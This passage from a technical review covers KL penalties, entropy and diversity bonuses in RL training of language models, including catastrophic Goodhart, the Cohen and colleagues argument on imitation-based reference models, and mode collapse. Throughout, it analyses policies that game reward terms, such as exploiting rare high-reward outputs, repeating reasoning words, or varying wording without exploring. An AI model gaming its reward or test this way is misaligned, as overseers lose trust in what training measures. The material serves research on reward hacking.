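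Meanwhile the policy writes what the reference model would have written in all but one response in 100,000, and so satisfies the KL penalty while barely changing its behaviour. If utility has a light tail, its average must approach the reference model's as the KL divergence goes to zero, however high the measured reward. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The result carries over to language models because the reward depends only on the finished text, so we can reweight whole texts by their reward and then work out the next-token probabilities that produce them.

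If the error instead has a light tail and is independent of utility, Kwa and colleagues prove that average utility grows without limit as β goes to zero, provided that utility has no upper bound. The weight exp((V + X)/β) is the product of exp(V/β) and exp(X/β), and because V and X are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of V. The policy therefore shifts towards useful responses just as it would if there were no error. For example, if V and X are both normal with variance 1, average utility at the optimum is 1/β. Halving β from 0.5 to 0.25 doubles average utility from 2 to 4, while the KL divergence rises from 4 nats to 16.

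Real errors are probably not independent of utility, and even dependence that seems mild can invalidate the result. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of utility but varies widely only for mediocre responses. Selecting for high reward then favours mediocre responses with large positive errors, and utility stops growing.

To see which case applies in practice, they tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked approximately normal, and so light-tailed, though one plot for Starling on random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with very high rewards. A policy that produced the best of these 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35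 nats from the reference model and gain only about 0.03 in average reward. This is decent evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in those two models, though it concerns the whole reward rather than the error alone, and a stronger search might find sequences with higher rewards.

The theorem also doesn't apply when the reward has an upper limit. If a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, a policy that changes one response in 100,000 raises its average reward by at most 0.00001. Capping an unbounded reward has the same effect, but it can introduce errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent that, with capped rewards, would have no incentive to avoid very large losses.

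When the reward has no upper bound, a learner's capability could matter a good deal, because the theorem shows only that a bad policy exists, not that training will find it. In the middle row, it would take about a trillion samples from the reference model to see one reward above a million. A learner that could work out what such a response looks like wouldn't need that many samples to find one.

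An automatic controller that holds the KL divergence at a target may not help. When the reward error is heavy-tailed, Kwa and colleagues expect utility to end up close to the reference model's, because at a fixed divergence, making rare exploits more extreme raises the policy's reward more than giving better answers does. They base this on a toy model rather than a proof.

### A reference model that only imitates

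So far, this section has assumed that the reference model can be trusted. In practice, the reference model is trained to imitate people, and Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that the KL penalty's protection fails because the model is only an imitation.

Part of the problem is that KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so two small divergences don't bound a third. Suppose the people being imitated never take a certain action, but the reference model gives it a probability of 0.001 because its training data don't rule it out. The people's divergence from the model is only 0.001 nats. A policy that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the people. Imitation training controls the people's divergence from the model and the penalty controls the policy's, but safety depends on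 the policy's divergence from the people, which neither controls.

Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator called Solomonoff induction. It considers every possible program as an explanation of its data, gives a program of n bits a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ, and then shifts weight towards the programs that predict best. Write K(·) for the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something. Let E be an event that has just happened for the first time, U any utility function, and v any value below the best one achievable. Some policy then achieves more than v while satisfying

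$$
D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\le\Delta\ln 2,\qquad \Delta=K(U)+K(E)+K\big(v\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(h)\big)+d
$$

where π_ref(h) is the probability the imitator gave to the history so far and d is a small constant. (The published statement divides by ln 2, which is looser; the last step of the proof gives this version.) The proof runs as follows.

1. Take any program that the imitator considers as an account of how people act. Build a twin that behaves identically until E happens and afterwards runs a search for a policy worth more than v.
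2. The twin needs extra code to recognise E, compute U, know when the search has succeeded and join the pieces together. That comes to at most Δ bits, so its starting weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
3. Until E happens, the twin and the original make the same predictions. No amount of data from before E can change the ratio of their weights.
4. Every program has such a twin, so when E happens the twins together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight.
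5. The imitator therefore gives any course of action at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it. The log-ratio is never more than Δ ln 2, so neither is its average, the KL divergence.

If Δ were 100 bits, the bound would be 69 nats over the rest of the agent's life, whether it took a thousand more actions or a billion. With β at 0.001, the penalty would be at most about 0.07, against a utility that runs from 0 to 1. Before E, the policy can copy the imitator and incur no penalty. The bound also doesn't depend on what people would have done. They might never behave like the reward-seeking policy, but the imitator can't rule this out in a situation it has not seen.

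More training data helps only because events in the data are no longer unprecedented, so E has to be more complicated and K(E) rises. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses events of the form "time step T has arrived". However long the agent has been running, some later T has a short description, such as a huge power of ten. That T may lie far beyond any real deployment, so the result is less alarming than it sounds. Cohen and colleagues informally compare the problem to that of self-driving cars, which continue to meet new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

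This result rests on several assumptions that may not hold for a real language model. Nobody can compute Solomonoff induction, and a network trained by gradient descent need not give simple behaviours as much probability as it would. The agent must also be able to find a near-optimal policy, which today's training may not achieve, and the result is worrying only if near-optimal policies are harmful. A limit well below Δ ln 2 could also still work. Cohen and colleagues reply that Solomonoff induction is an idealisation of careful, open-minded reasoning, so its failures may also appear in imitators as they improve. A policy they trained from a language model under a 20-nat limit learned to say almost nothing, a simple behaviour unlike that of the people it imitated, but they acknowledge that this supports only parts of the argument and not the whole theorem.

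If this argument holds, the capability of both the optimiser and the reference model matters. A stronger optimiser is more likely to find the reward-seeking policy, and a reference model that gives some probability to a wider range of behaviour is less likely to exclude it.

### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose using a pessimistic imitator as the reference model. The imitator keeps a set of models that remain plausible given the data, and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If three plausible models give an action probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the imitator gives it 0. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person what to do.

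If the true model of the trusted people is in the set, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than they would. The policy's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the people, so limiting its divergence from the imitator also limits its divergence from the people. Under that limit, the policy never takes an action that the people would never take.

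The true model stays in the set with probability at least 1 − δ if the plausibility cutoff is below δ times that model's starting weight. A model that takes 1,000 bits to write down has a starting weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so the set has to include some extremely unlikely candidates. Each additional candidate can only lower the minimums and increase the requests for help. These requests become rarer over time, since the sum over all time of the cubed probability of asking is finite. But people must be available to answer them, and in a bad case the minimums are zero for every action, so the agent can do nothing alone. The method also limits useful superhuman behaviour as well as dangerous behaviour, and no one has a practical way to compute it. Cohen and colleagues suggest a collection of separately trained models as a possible step, but hesitate to recommend it where a mistake could be catastrophic.

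### Diversity under the penalty

Developers might also hope that staying near the reference model preserves its variety. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, a paper that later appeared at the ICLR 2026 conference, show that common settings define an optimum with little variety in it. From the formula for π*, the relative probability of two responses is

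$$
\ln\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\ln\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}
$$

If the reference model gives two responses equal probability, a reward difference of 0.1 with β at 0.001 makes the optimal policy more than 10⁴³ times as likely to produce the higher-reward response. If the rewards are equal, as they are for two correct maths answers, the optimal policy keeps the reference model's ratio between them whatever β is. For example, a method that the reference model uses in 1% of its correct answers stays at 1%.

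This explains collapse when rewards vary, but explains less when all correct answers earn the same reward. In that case, the optimum keeps the correct answers' relative probabilities from the reference model, so it doesn't worsen any imbalance between them. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with full reward for both, and all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed onto a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the original model preferred. The formula cannot explain a run that settled on 2, so chance in the sampling presumably contributed.

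*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers another explanation for mode collapse. With 0/1 rewards and a very small β, the ideal target is the reference model restricted to correct answers, which preserves its variety among those answers. A real network may be unable to represent that distribution exactly. Among the policies it can represent, a small β favours whichever is most often correct, even if that policy always gives the same answer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to maximising average reward. The KL penalty counteracts this pressure but doesn't remove it, so the paper proposes dividing each reward by the probability of its outcome.

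*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because the optimal policy gives nonzero probability to every response that the reference model does. Both results follow from the same formula but define collapse differently. A response with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ is still possible, but in practice it will never be sampled.

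The usual KL penalty can also stay small when the policy loses variety, because of the direction in which it measures divergence. Suppose the reference model uses method A for 90% of its answers and method B for 10%, while the policy uses B only once in a million answers. The penalty averages over the policy's own answers, nearly all of which use A, so it is only 0.11 nats. The forward KL divergence, which averages over the reference model's answers, is about 1.06 nats. *ARMOR* (2026) reports this pattern in training. Increasing β sharply reduced the measured divergence, while the forward divergence fell much more slowly.

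Switching the penalty to forward KL is not a reliable fix. GX-Chen and colleagues show that its optimum also keeps the reference model's ratio between equally rewarded answers. They instead change the reward by choosing one good response as an anchor. To the reward of each response above a quality threshold, they add β times the log of the anchor's probability under the reference model divided by that response's probability. All responses above the threshold are then equally likely at the optimum. In the 1-or-2 task, many runs then gave both answers almost equally often. On open-ended prompts, the forward-KL version of the method produced an average of 4.62 distinct kinds of answer, compared with 3.96 for GRPO, but both had the same embedding-based diversity score of 0.193. The method equalises the probabilities of texts, not ideas, so an idea that can be worded in more ways still gets more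 probability, as it does with an entropy bonus.

*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) applies the penalty only to changes in the distribution of correct answers, so the policy is not penalised for making fewer mistakes. In its maths experiments, this gave higher accuracy than an ordinary KL penalty of similar strength. *SAGE* (2026) reviews attempts to remove, relax or replace the penalty and finds that they can widen the range of solutions, but often make training unstable, lead to reward hacking or reduce accuracy on a single attempt.

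### Stronger divergences

Another group of proposals makes the penalty stricter. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL divergence is too weak to prevent over-optimisation and add a chi-squared penalty, which depends on the average probability ratio and not on its logarithm:

$$
C=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]
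$$

C is 1 when the two policies agree. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β at 0.1, the best policy under a KL penalty can make a response up to about 22,000 times as likely as the reference model does. Under the mixed penalty, the limit is about 11 times, up to a constant factor.

In the earlier heavy-tailed example, raising a probability from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁵ added only 0.00015 nats of KL divergence but raised C from 1 to 101. The protection C offers depends on the reward's standard deviation under the reference model. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the gain in average reward is at most that standard deviation times √(C − 1), so the inequality gives no bound if the standard deviation is infinite. An example is a tail of 1/t^1.5, where the same shift in probability would raise C only to 1.1.

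Huang and colleagues prove that their method learns a policy nearly as good as any policy that the preference data cover well. Ordinary methods need data that cover every policy the model could represent. They assume that rewards are bounded, that people's choices follow a standard statistical model, and that the network can represent the best policy. The ideal β also depends on quantities that developers don't know.

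For agents that act over many steps, *Correlated Proxies* (2024) also changes what the penalty compares. Small differences in actions can lead an agent to very different states, so the paper compares occupancy measures, which record how often each policy reaches each state and takes each action there. In its test environments, this gave a higher true reward than penalising differences in actions, and chi-squared often did better than KL. The change matters less for a language model, because its state is the text it has written and a divergence over whole responses already covers the states it reaches. Comparing occupancy measures also doesn't solve the problem with heavy tails, which Kwa and colleagues say applies to KL divergence over occupancy measures too.

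*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) restates the formula for this penalty's weight as the standard deviation of the measured reward times √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between measured and true reward under the reference policy. A correlation of 0.9 gives a weight of 0.44 standard deviations, and a correlation of 0.5 gives 0.87. With this weight, the penalised objective is a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, so a policy that scores above zero improves the true reward. However, developers need an estimate of r to set the weight, which requires measuring the true reward on at least a sample of the reference policy's behaviour.

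## Experiments on entropy and diversity bonuses

Published training runs with entropy bonuses show crude failures more often than subtle ones. Entropy falls despite the bonus, or it rises until the text stops making sense. In theory, a policy can also satisfy the bonus by varying its wording at random while solving every problem the same way. Subtle failures like this do exist, but they are harder to establish because few experiments measure whether a policy is using a new method or only new wording.

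### One coefficient, opposite results

*Magistral* (2025), the technical report on the French company Mistral's first reasoning model, compares two training runs of a 3-billion-parameter model with the same entropy bonus coefficient. Entropy fell despite the bonus when the model trained on maths problems alone, but rose out of control when it trained on maths and programming problems together. Mistral lists the bonus among the approaches it tried and dropped.

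Mistral does not explain the difference, but the variety of the data may be part of the reason. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* trained a 7-billion-parameter model on subsets of a maths dataset and found that less varied subsets mostly led to lower entropy. If that holds more widely, adding code would raise entropy even without a bonus. Programs also allow more choices than equations do, such as variable names and the order of definitions. Whatever the cause, a coefficient tuned on one dataset may be badly wrong for another.

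Mistral preferred to adjust a limit that was already part of the training algorithm. GRPO inherits a rule called clipping from an older method, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization). For each token, the trainer computes the ratio ρ between its probability under the updated policy and its probability under the policy that wrote the response. With an advantage of A, the token contributes

$$
\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A\big)
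$$

to the objective. If A is positive, a token has no further effect once its probability has grown by a factor of 1 + ε_high. A common value for ε_high is 0.2, and Mistral moved it between 0.26 and 0.28 during training.

The upper limit matters only for tokens that start out fairly unlikely. A token with a probability of 0.9 can become at most 1.11 times as likely, so it never reaches the limit. A token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one round when ε_high is 0.2, and to 0.0128 when it is 0.28. After ten rounds at the limit, the token is 6.2 times as likely as at the start with ε_high at 0.2, and 11.8 times as likely with it at 0.28. Raising the limit therefore lets rare tokens from successful responses become common faster.

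In Mistral's runs, the higher limit kept entropy up on maths alone but let it fall on the mixture. *Revisiting Entropy* also found that an upper limit of 0.28 prevented entropy from collapsing and even raised it. The limit still needs tuning. Mistral adjusted it by hand, and used 0.3 for a model that had first learned from written-out reasoning and had far lower entropy. Its advantage over a bonus is that it adds no term the policy could satisfy just by being more random. A rare token gains probability only if it appears in a response that scored well, though some of the tokens that gain will still be mere synonyms.

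### The vocabulary tail

A language model chooses each token from a large vocabulary, almost all of which is wrong at any given point. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, has a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on average, fewer than five of them have a probability above one in a million at a given step. The paper calls the rest the tail.

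Entropy increases fastest when probability moves from likely tokens to very unlikely ones. The derivative of entropy with respect to a token's probability p is −(1 + ln p), so moving a small amount of probability δ from one token to another raises entropy by δ times the natural log of the first token's probability divided by the second's. Moving δ from a token at 0.5 to a plausible alternative at 0.1 adds 1.6δ, while moving it to a token at one in a million adds 13.1δ, about eight times as much. With a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens, entropy reaches its maximum of ln 152,064, or 11.9 nats per token, when every token is equally likely.

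Hu and colleagues prove a bound on this effect. For any threshold δ, at most 1/δ tokens can have a probability of δ or more, so at least V − 1/δ tokens lie below it, where V is the vocabulary size. Each of these has a factor |1 + ln p| of at least |1 + ln δ|. At a threshold of one in 100,000, at least 52,064 tokens have a factor of 10.5 or more. At one in a million, the bound is uninformative because 1/δ is larger than the vocabulary, so the figure of fewer than five tokens comes from Hu and colleagues' count, not the proof. They add that the bonus applies this pressure at every token, so it accumulates over a long response.

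The factors overstate the danger at the start of training, as Hu and colleagues partly acknowledge. A model computes its probabilities with a softmax, which scales the change to each token by that token's current probability. The bonus pushes on a token's raw score with a strength of −p(ln p + H), where p is the token's probability and H is the entropy at that step. Suppose the policy gives its most likely token about 90%, a good alternative about 10%, and 150,000 tail tokens 0.1% between them. The push on the alternative is then about 0.2, and the push on the whole tail is about 0.02. But if the tail's share grows to 5%, the push on it grows to about 0.7. This would explain why entropy can look stable for a long time and then explode.

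The objective does little to prevent random text. By the earlier formula, with α at 0.05, the best policy under an entropy bonus makes any given correct response e²⁰ times as likely as any given incorrect one. But there are about e^11,932 possible texts of 1,000 tokens, almost all of them nonsense, so the best policy produces random text unless correct responses are also extremely numerous. The policy usually stays coherent in training because it starts from a model that writes well and changes in small steps. When Hu and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.05, their policy degraded to the uniform distribution and reached the entropy limit. This result matches the calculation only roughly, because GRPO rescales rewards.

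This collapse meets only part of the definition of cheap satisfaction. The policy maximises measured entropy without exploring anything useful, but it also loses the task reward because random tokens don't solve maths problems. A developer would easily notice the problem and see it as training instability.

A policy can also raise its entropy by occasionally picking a random token from the low-probability tail. Doing this once in every 10,000 tokens adds about 2.2 nats over a 1,000-token response, more than the 1.39 nats available from choosing evenly among four strategies. About one response in ten then contains a stray token. The policy loses little task reward if most of these responses still earn it, but nearly a tenth if most don't.

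Hu and colleagues tested the tail's effect on accuracy by changing only which tokens the bonus covered. They used a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and tested it on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American maths contest. Accuracy was 57.9% with no bonus, 53.2% with a bonus over the full vocabulary, and 58.1% with a bonus over only the most probable tokens. This is good evidence that including the tail lowered accuracy, although one problem is worth 3.3 points and they did not repeat the training runs. Even without the tail, the bonus raised accuracy by only 0.2 points.

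### Restricting the bonus to plausible tokens

Shen, whose bound on the harm from random tokens appeared earlier, also proves that the size of a softmax policy's reward gradient is at most twice the policy's entropy. This is a reason to keep some entropy, because as entropy approaches zero, so does the gradient, and the policy stops learning whether or not it has found good answers. The remedy is therefore to keep the bonus but remove its bias towards bad tokens.

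Shen's method, AEnt, rescales the probabilities of the more probable tokens to add up to 1 and computes entropy from those alone. To keep that entropy within its band, it adjusts the coefficient λ after each step:

$$
\lambda\leftarrow\lambda+\beta\max(\tilde H_{\text{low}}-\tilde H,\,0)-\beta\max(\tilde H-\tilde H_{\text{high}},\,0)
$$

Here H̃ is the restricted entropy, H̃_low and H̃_high are the edges of the target band, and β sets the speed of adjustment. The coefficient λ also has fixed lower and upper limits. In one experiment, the band was 0.15 to 0.24, and λ started at 0.002 with limits of 0.0006 and 0.009.

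The restriction may be looser than it sounds. AEnt keeps the top 1 − p share of tokens, and Shen sets p to 0.33 or 0.25. If p is a share of the vocabulary, as the definition suggests, around 100,000 tokens remain, nearly all of which are also negligible by Hu and colleagues' count. The adjustable coefficient may then account for much of the benefit.

In *TRE*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) restrict the bonus much more tightly, using a method they call trust region entropy. One version counts only the two most probable tokens. The other counts the smallest set of tokens that together have 99% of the probability, so the bonus disappears wherever the policy gives one token at least 99%. They then multiply the result by the log of the vocabulary size divided by the log of the set size. With two tokens this factor is about 17, so the same coefficient gives their bonus a different weight from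 an ordinary one.

The table compares accuracy in all three studies. The figures for Shen are averages over six maths benchmarks. Countdown is a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers into an equation that equals a target. For Huang, Lu and colleagues, the last column uses the 99% version.

| Study | Model | Test | No bonus | Ordinary bonus | Restricted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
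| Shen | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Six benchmarks | 45.0% | 45.2% | 46.8% |
| Shen | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Six benchmarks | 61.6% | 62.5% | 64.4% |
| Huang, Lu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | MATH | 57.0% | 56.6% | 58.3% |
| Huang, Lu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Countdown | 64.1% | 63.2% | 67.0% |
| Huang, Lu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH | 73.5% | 73.7% | 74.3% |
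| Huang, Lu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Countdown | 72.4% | 72.6% | 75.3% |
| Hu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME 2024 | 57.9% | 53.2% | 58.1% |

The ordinary bonus changes accuracy by less than a point in six of the seven rows and reduces it by nearly five points in the seventh. The restricted bonus does slightly better than both alternatives in every row. Shen's figures probably overstate the accuracy of all the methods, since they come from whichever checkpoint had the highest average test score.

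Huang, Lu and colleagues also trained models on human preferences, using a learned reward model instead of an answer checker. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the 99% version raised the average reward from 3.24 to 3.88, by far its largest relative gain. But the reward model's scores range from about −3.5 to 4.0, so this average is close to the maximum. The researchers treat the reward as an accurate measure of answer quality and do not study reward hacking, so the gain could reflect better answers or more successful gaming of the task reward.

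None of these comparisons shows that a restricted bonus leads to more strategies, since even a bonus over two tokens can reward a choice between synonyms. Huang, Lu and colleagues track the average probability of the policy's most likely token, which rose to about 0.99 on MATH without a bonus and stayed near 0.92 with the 99% version. The policy was therefore less certain with the bonus, and slightly more accurate, but the comparison lacks a count of the different solutions it tried.

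Widening the set of tokens brought back part of the problem. On Countdown, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 67.0% to 65.7% when the set grew to cover 99.9% of the probability. In the version with a fixed number of tokens, accuracy fell from 66.3% with two tokens to 65.0% with ten. Both lower accuracies were still above the 64.1% the model reached with no bonus.

### Long responses

Huang, Lu and colleagues also varied the maximum response length while training the smaller model with an ordinary bonus. Coefficients of 0.001 and 0.0001 improved accuracy when the limit was short (512 tokens on MATH and 32 on Countdown). On MATH, every coefficient they tried reduced accuracy at limits of 4,096 tokens or more. On Countdown, the largest coefficient, 0.01, reduced accuracy by 30.0 points with a limit of 32 tokens and by 64.1 points, to almost zero, with a limit of 512. Even the smallest coefficient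 no longer helped at 512.

Their explanation is that errors accumulate. Suppose the policy picks an invalid token with probability ε at each step, and one invalid token ruins a response. A response of T tokens then avoids being ruined with probability (1 − ε)^T. If ε is one in 10,000, that probability is 95% for 512-token responses but only 44% for 8,192-token responses. The formula probably overstates the damage, because real responses are often shorter than the limit and a reasoning model can recover from some invalid tokens. A longer response also has more positions that can earn the bonus, while the task reward still can't exceed 1, so lengthening responses has much the same effect as raising the coefficient.

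This makes the problem more relevant to current reasoning models, which can write tens of thousands of tokens, than to older ones. The cause is the length of the output rather than the model's skill, so a stronger model that solved the same problems in fewer tokens would be less prone to it.

One of Shen's control experiments comes closest to meeting the full definition of cheap satisfaction. Shen kept the restricted entropy but fixed its coefficient. Partway through training, entropy rose sharply and responses grew longer, but the extra text repeated patterns of reasoning and test scores held steady. With the adjustable coefficient, responses were shorter and scores were similar.

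This result also fits the earlier prediction that an entropy bonus favours long solutions. The evidence is limited, though, because Shen describes the repetition without counting it and reports a correlation between entropy and length that doesn't show which drove the other. Test scores alone would not have revealed the problem, since the two models were equally accurate.

### When entropy helps

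Entropy can also guide training without being a reward. In *Reasoning with Exploration*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) first examined where a 7-billion-parameter model was uncertain. Entropy was higher at words that connect steps of an argument, such as "first", "because" and "however", and in sentences where the model checked its own work. It was also higher in sentences unlike anything the model wrote before reinforcement learning. This suggests that high entropy often marks a choice between lines of argument. Some of it may instead reflect a choice between words, because connecting words have more synonyms than most, and the averages don't separate the two kinds of choice.

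Their method adds an amount ψ to each token's advantage A:

$$
\psi=\min\left(\alpha H,\ \frac{|A|}{\kappa}\right)
$$

The GRPO experiments use α = 0.4 and κ = 2. If a token's advantage is 1 and the entropy at that point is 0.5 nats, the advantage becomes 1.2. If the entropy is 2 nats, the cap applies and the advantage becomes 1.5. The cap also prevents the addition from changing the sign of the advantage, so a token from a failed response still loses probability, but more slowly.

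The trainer treats H here as a fixed number and computes no gradient through it, so the term doesn't directly push the policy toward higher entropy as an ordinary entropy bonus would. When an uncertain choice leads to a correct answer, the larger advantage makes that choice more probable, which lowers entropy there and shrinks the addition next time. Cheng and colleagues argue that this prevents the policy from exploiting the term. They contrast it with an earlier attempt by other researchers to reward a model for using words typical of reasoning, where the model learned to repeat those words without reasoning, a failure that readers can easily notice.

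Adding the same amount to the advantage of every token the policy might choose at a given point has no effect on average, because the probabilities must still sum to 1. GRPO relies on the same fact when it subtracts the group's mean reward. Below the cap, the method's addition depends only on the entropy at that point and not on the token chosen, so its average effect is nearly zero. The method's effect must therefore come largely from the cap and from chance in a limited number of samples. Where the cap applies, advantages of 1 and −1 become 1.5 and −0.5, so at very uncertain points successes get three times as much weight as failures.

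Cheng and colleagues report higher accuracy on single attempts, with both GRPO and PPO, and larger gains in the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds, measured with up to 256 attempts per problem on AIME. The policy also wrote longer responses without repeating itself more. These are the right kinds of measurement because the training term rewards neither success over many attempts nor low repetition. The baseline already included the higher clipping limit, so the gains are in addition to any from that limit.

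An ordinary entropy bonus can also help if its coefficient is adjusted during training. *Revisiting Entropy* measured a model's entropy before training, then switched the bonus on whenever entropy fell below that level and raised the coefficient for as long as it stayed there. Entropy dropped at first, then recovered and hovered around its starting level. Accuracy on AIME 2024 ended higher than in training without the bonus, where it rose quickly and then levelled off. A positive coefficient also made the model less overconfident in its wrong answers.

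The same study computed the rank correlation between entropy and performance on seven benchmarks over the course of training. A correlation of 1 means that the two always rise and fall together, and −1 means that one always rises as the other falls.

| Benchmark | Average accuracy over 64 attempts | Chance that at least one of 64 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
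| MATH500 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| AMC 2023 | −0.13 | 0.59 |
| Minerva | −0.15 | 0.57 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | −0.89 | −0.19 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 0.63 | −0.32 |

The study concludes that entropy is not a reliable guide to performance on most benchmarks. This is clearly true of average accuracy, but the correlations with success over many attempts, in the right-hand column, are positive for all five maths benchmarks. Success over many attempts is the better sign of real variety in the model's solutions, so on maths entropy seems to carry some information about the variety developers want. This counts against the view that entropy measures only wording. However, the correlations are moderate at best, and they mix the effect of entropy with everything else that changes during training. They also disappear outside maths, the only subject the model trained on.

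### Rewarding variety between responses

A diversity bonus scores whole responses, which should make random tokens less useful. Older research on curiosity in agents gives a warning, known as the noisy-television problem. To encourage exploration, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching situations it failed to predict. In a maze, this works well at first, because the agent predicts familiar corridors accurately and gets more reward by moving on. But if one wall has a television showing random static, the agent can never learn to predict it, so it keeps getting rewarded for watching and stays in front of the screen.

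By watching static, the agent maximises the novelty measure but stops exploring, and this doesn't take much intelligence. One group of remedies rewards an agent for improving its predictions instead of for making errors. The agent then gets no reward for watching static, because it never gets better at predicting it, but a new corridor provides a reward until the agent has learned it.

Text, like static, can vary in many ways that don't matter. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, for example, the outputs drifted into another language. Their remedy, a classifier of meaning, still has to recognise which differences matter. Another approach is to tie the variety to something the trainer controls.

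Hu and colleagues do this in their method, Info-GRPO. For each problem the policy writes 16 responses, eight to the ordinary prompt and eight to a prompt with an added line that names a random seed from 1 to 10. The aim is for each seed to lead to its own line of reasoning, with little randomness once the seed is fixed. The natural measure is the mutual information between the seed z and the response Y:

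$$
I(Y;z)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid z)
$$

This resembles the split between strategy and wording, with the seed in place of the strategy. Random synonyms don't help because they add the same amount to both terms, and those amounts cancel out. The tail loses its advantage in the same way.

But a policy can also maximize mutual information without finding different proofs. With ten equally likely seeds, mutual information can't exceed ln 10, or 2.30 nats. A policy reaches that maximum if its ten seeds lead to ten different proofs, but also if it copies the seed number into the first line and then writes the same proof every time. Copying a number is easier than finding ten proofs and loses almost no task reward.

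The version that Hu and colleagues train differs from this formula, and has a different gap. They estimate the first entropy from the responses to the ordinary prompt and give it half weight. The full term is

$$
\lambda\left(0.5\,H(Y\mid\text{no seed})-H(Y\mid z)\right)
$$

with λ at 0.005. Nothing in this expression compares one seed with another. A policy that gave the same fixed response to every seed would make the second entropy zero, which is the best possible value, and could still collect the first by varying its wording when it saw no seed.

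Their measurements suggest that the policy did not go that far. The embeddings of responses to different seeds were, on average, markedly further apart than those of responses to the same seed. This is encouraging, but both the embedding model and the averaging can overstate how much responses differ in substance. They acknowledge that they did not run the most informative control, which would give every response the same seed. Without it, they cannot rule out that some or all of the gain came from lower entropy on half the responses rather than from a link between seeds and strategies.

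Info-GRPO's accuracy results are better than those for most entropy bonuses. On AIME 2024, the model from the earlier tail experiment scored 62.1% with Info-GRPO and 57.9% with GRPO. A majority vote over eight Info-GRPO responses reached 80% on the same problems, which took 64 responses with GRPO. Adding seeds to the prompt without the entropy terms lowered accuracy. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy over five maths benchmarks was 45.0% for GRPO, 42.2% for GRPO with seeds and 49.1% for the full method. Raising the weight on the first entropy from 0.5 to 1, its weight in the mutual information formula, made training unstable and cut accuracy on AIME 2024 to 52.5%, below plain GRPO.

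Hu and colleagues also found that more variety does not always bring more correct answers. When they replaced the plain seed numbers with hints suggesting different styles of reasoning, diversity rose slightly, from 0.300 to 0.307, and accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 25.0% to 23.3%. With Qwen2.5-7B, the least specialised of their four starting models, Info-GRPO produced the most diverse responses of any method on AIME 2025, but its accuracy was 8.8%, compared with 10.8% for GRPO and 12.1% for the best alternative.

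They put this down to the starting model, which could not produce enough valid lines of reasoning to vary. Averaged over five benchmarks, the method gained only 0.2 points over GRPO with that model, compared with 2.9 to 4.0 points with the other three. If their explanation is right, pressure for variety led the weak model to make varied mistakes but helped the models that were better at maths reach correct answers. But the four models differ in training data and design as well as skill, and the AIME 2025 gap between Info-GRPO and GRPO is less than one problem out of 30.

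## Experiments on length penalties and format rewards

Length and format terms are simpler to compute than entropy, and a reader can often see from a single response whether the model did what its developers wanted. Experiments on these terms therefore include clearer cases of a model satisfying the term without behaving as intended than the entropy experiments do. It is harder to tell whether the reasoning a model left out mattered, because most researchers report accuracy and length without separately measuring the quality of the reasoning.

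### Rewards for answering without thinking

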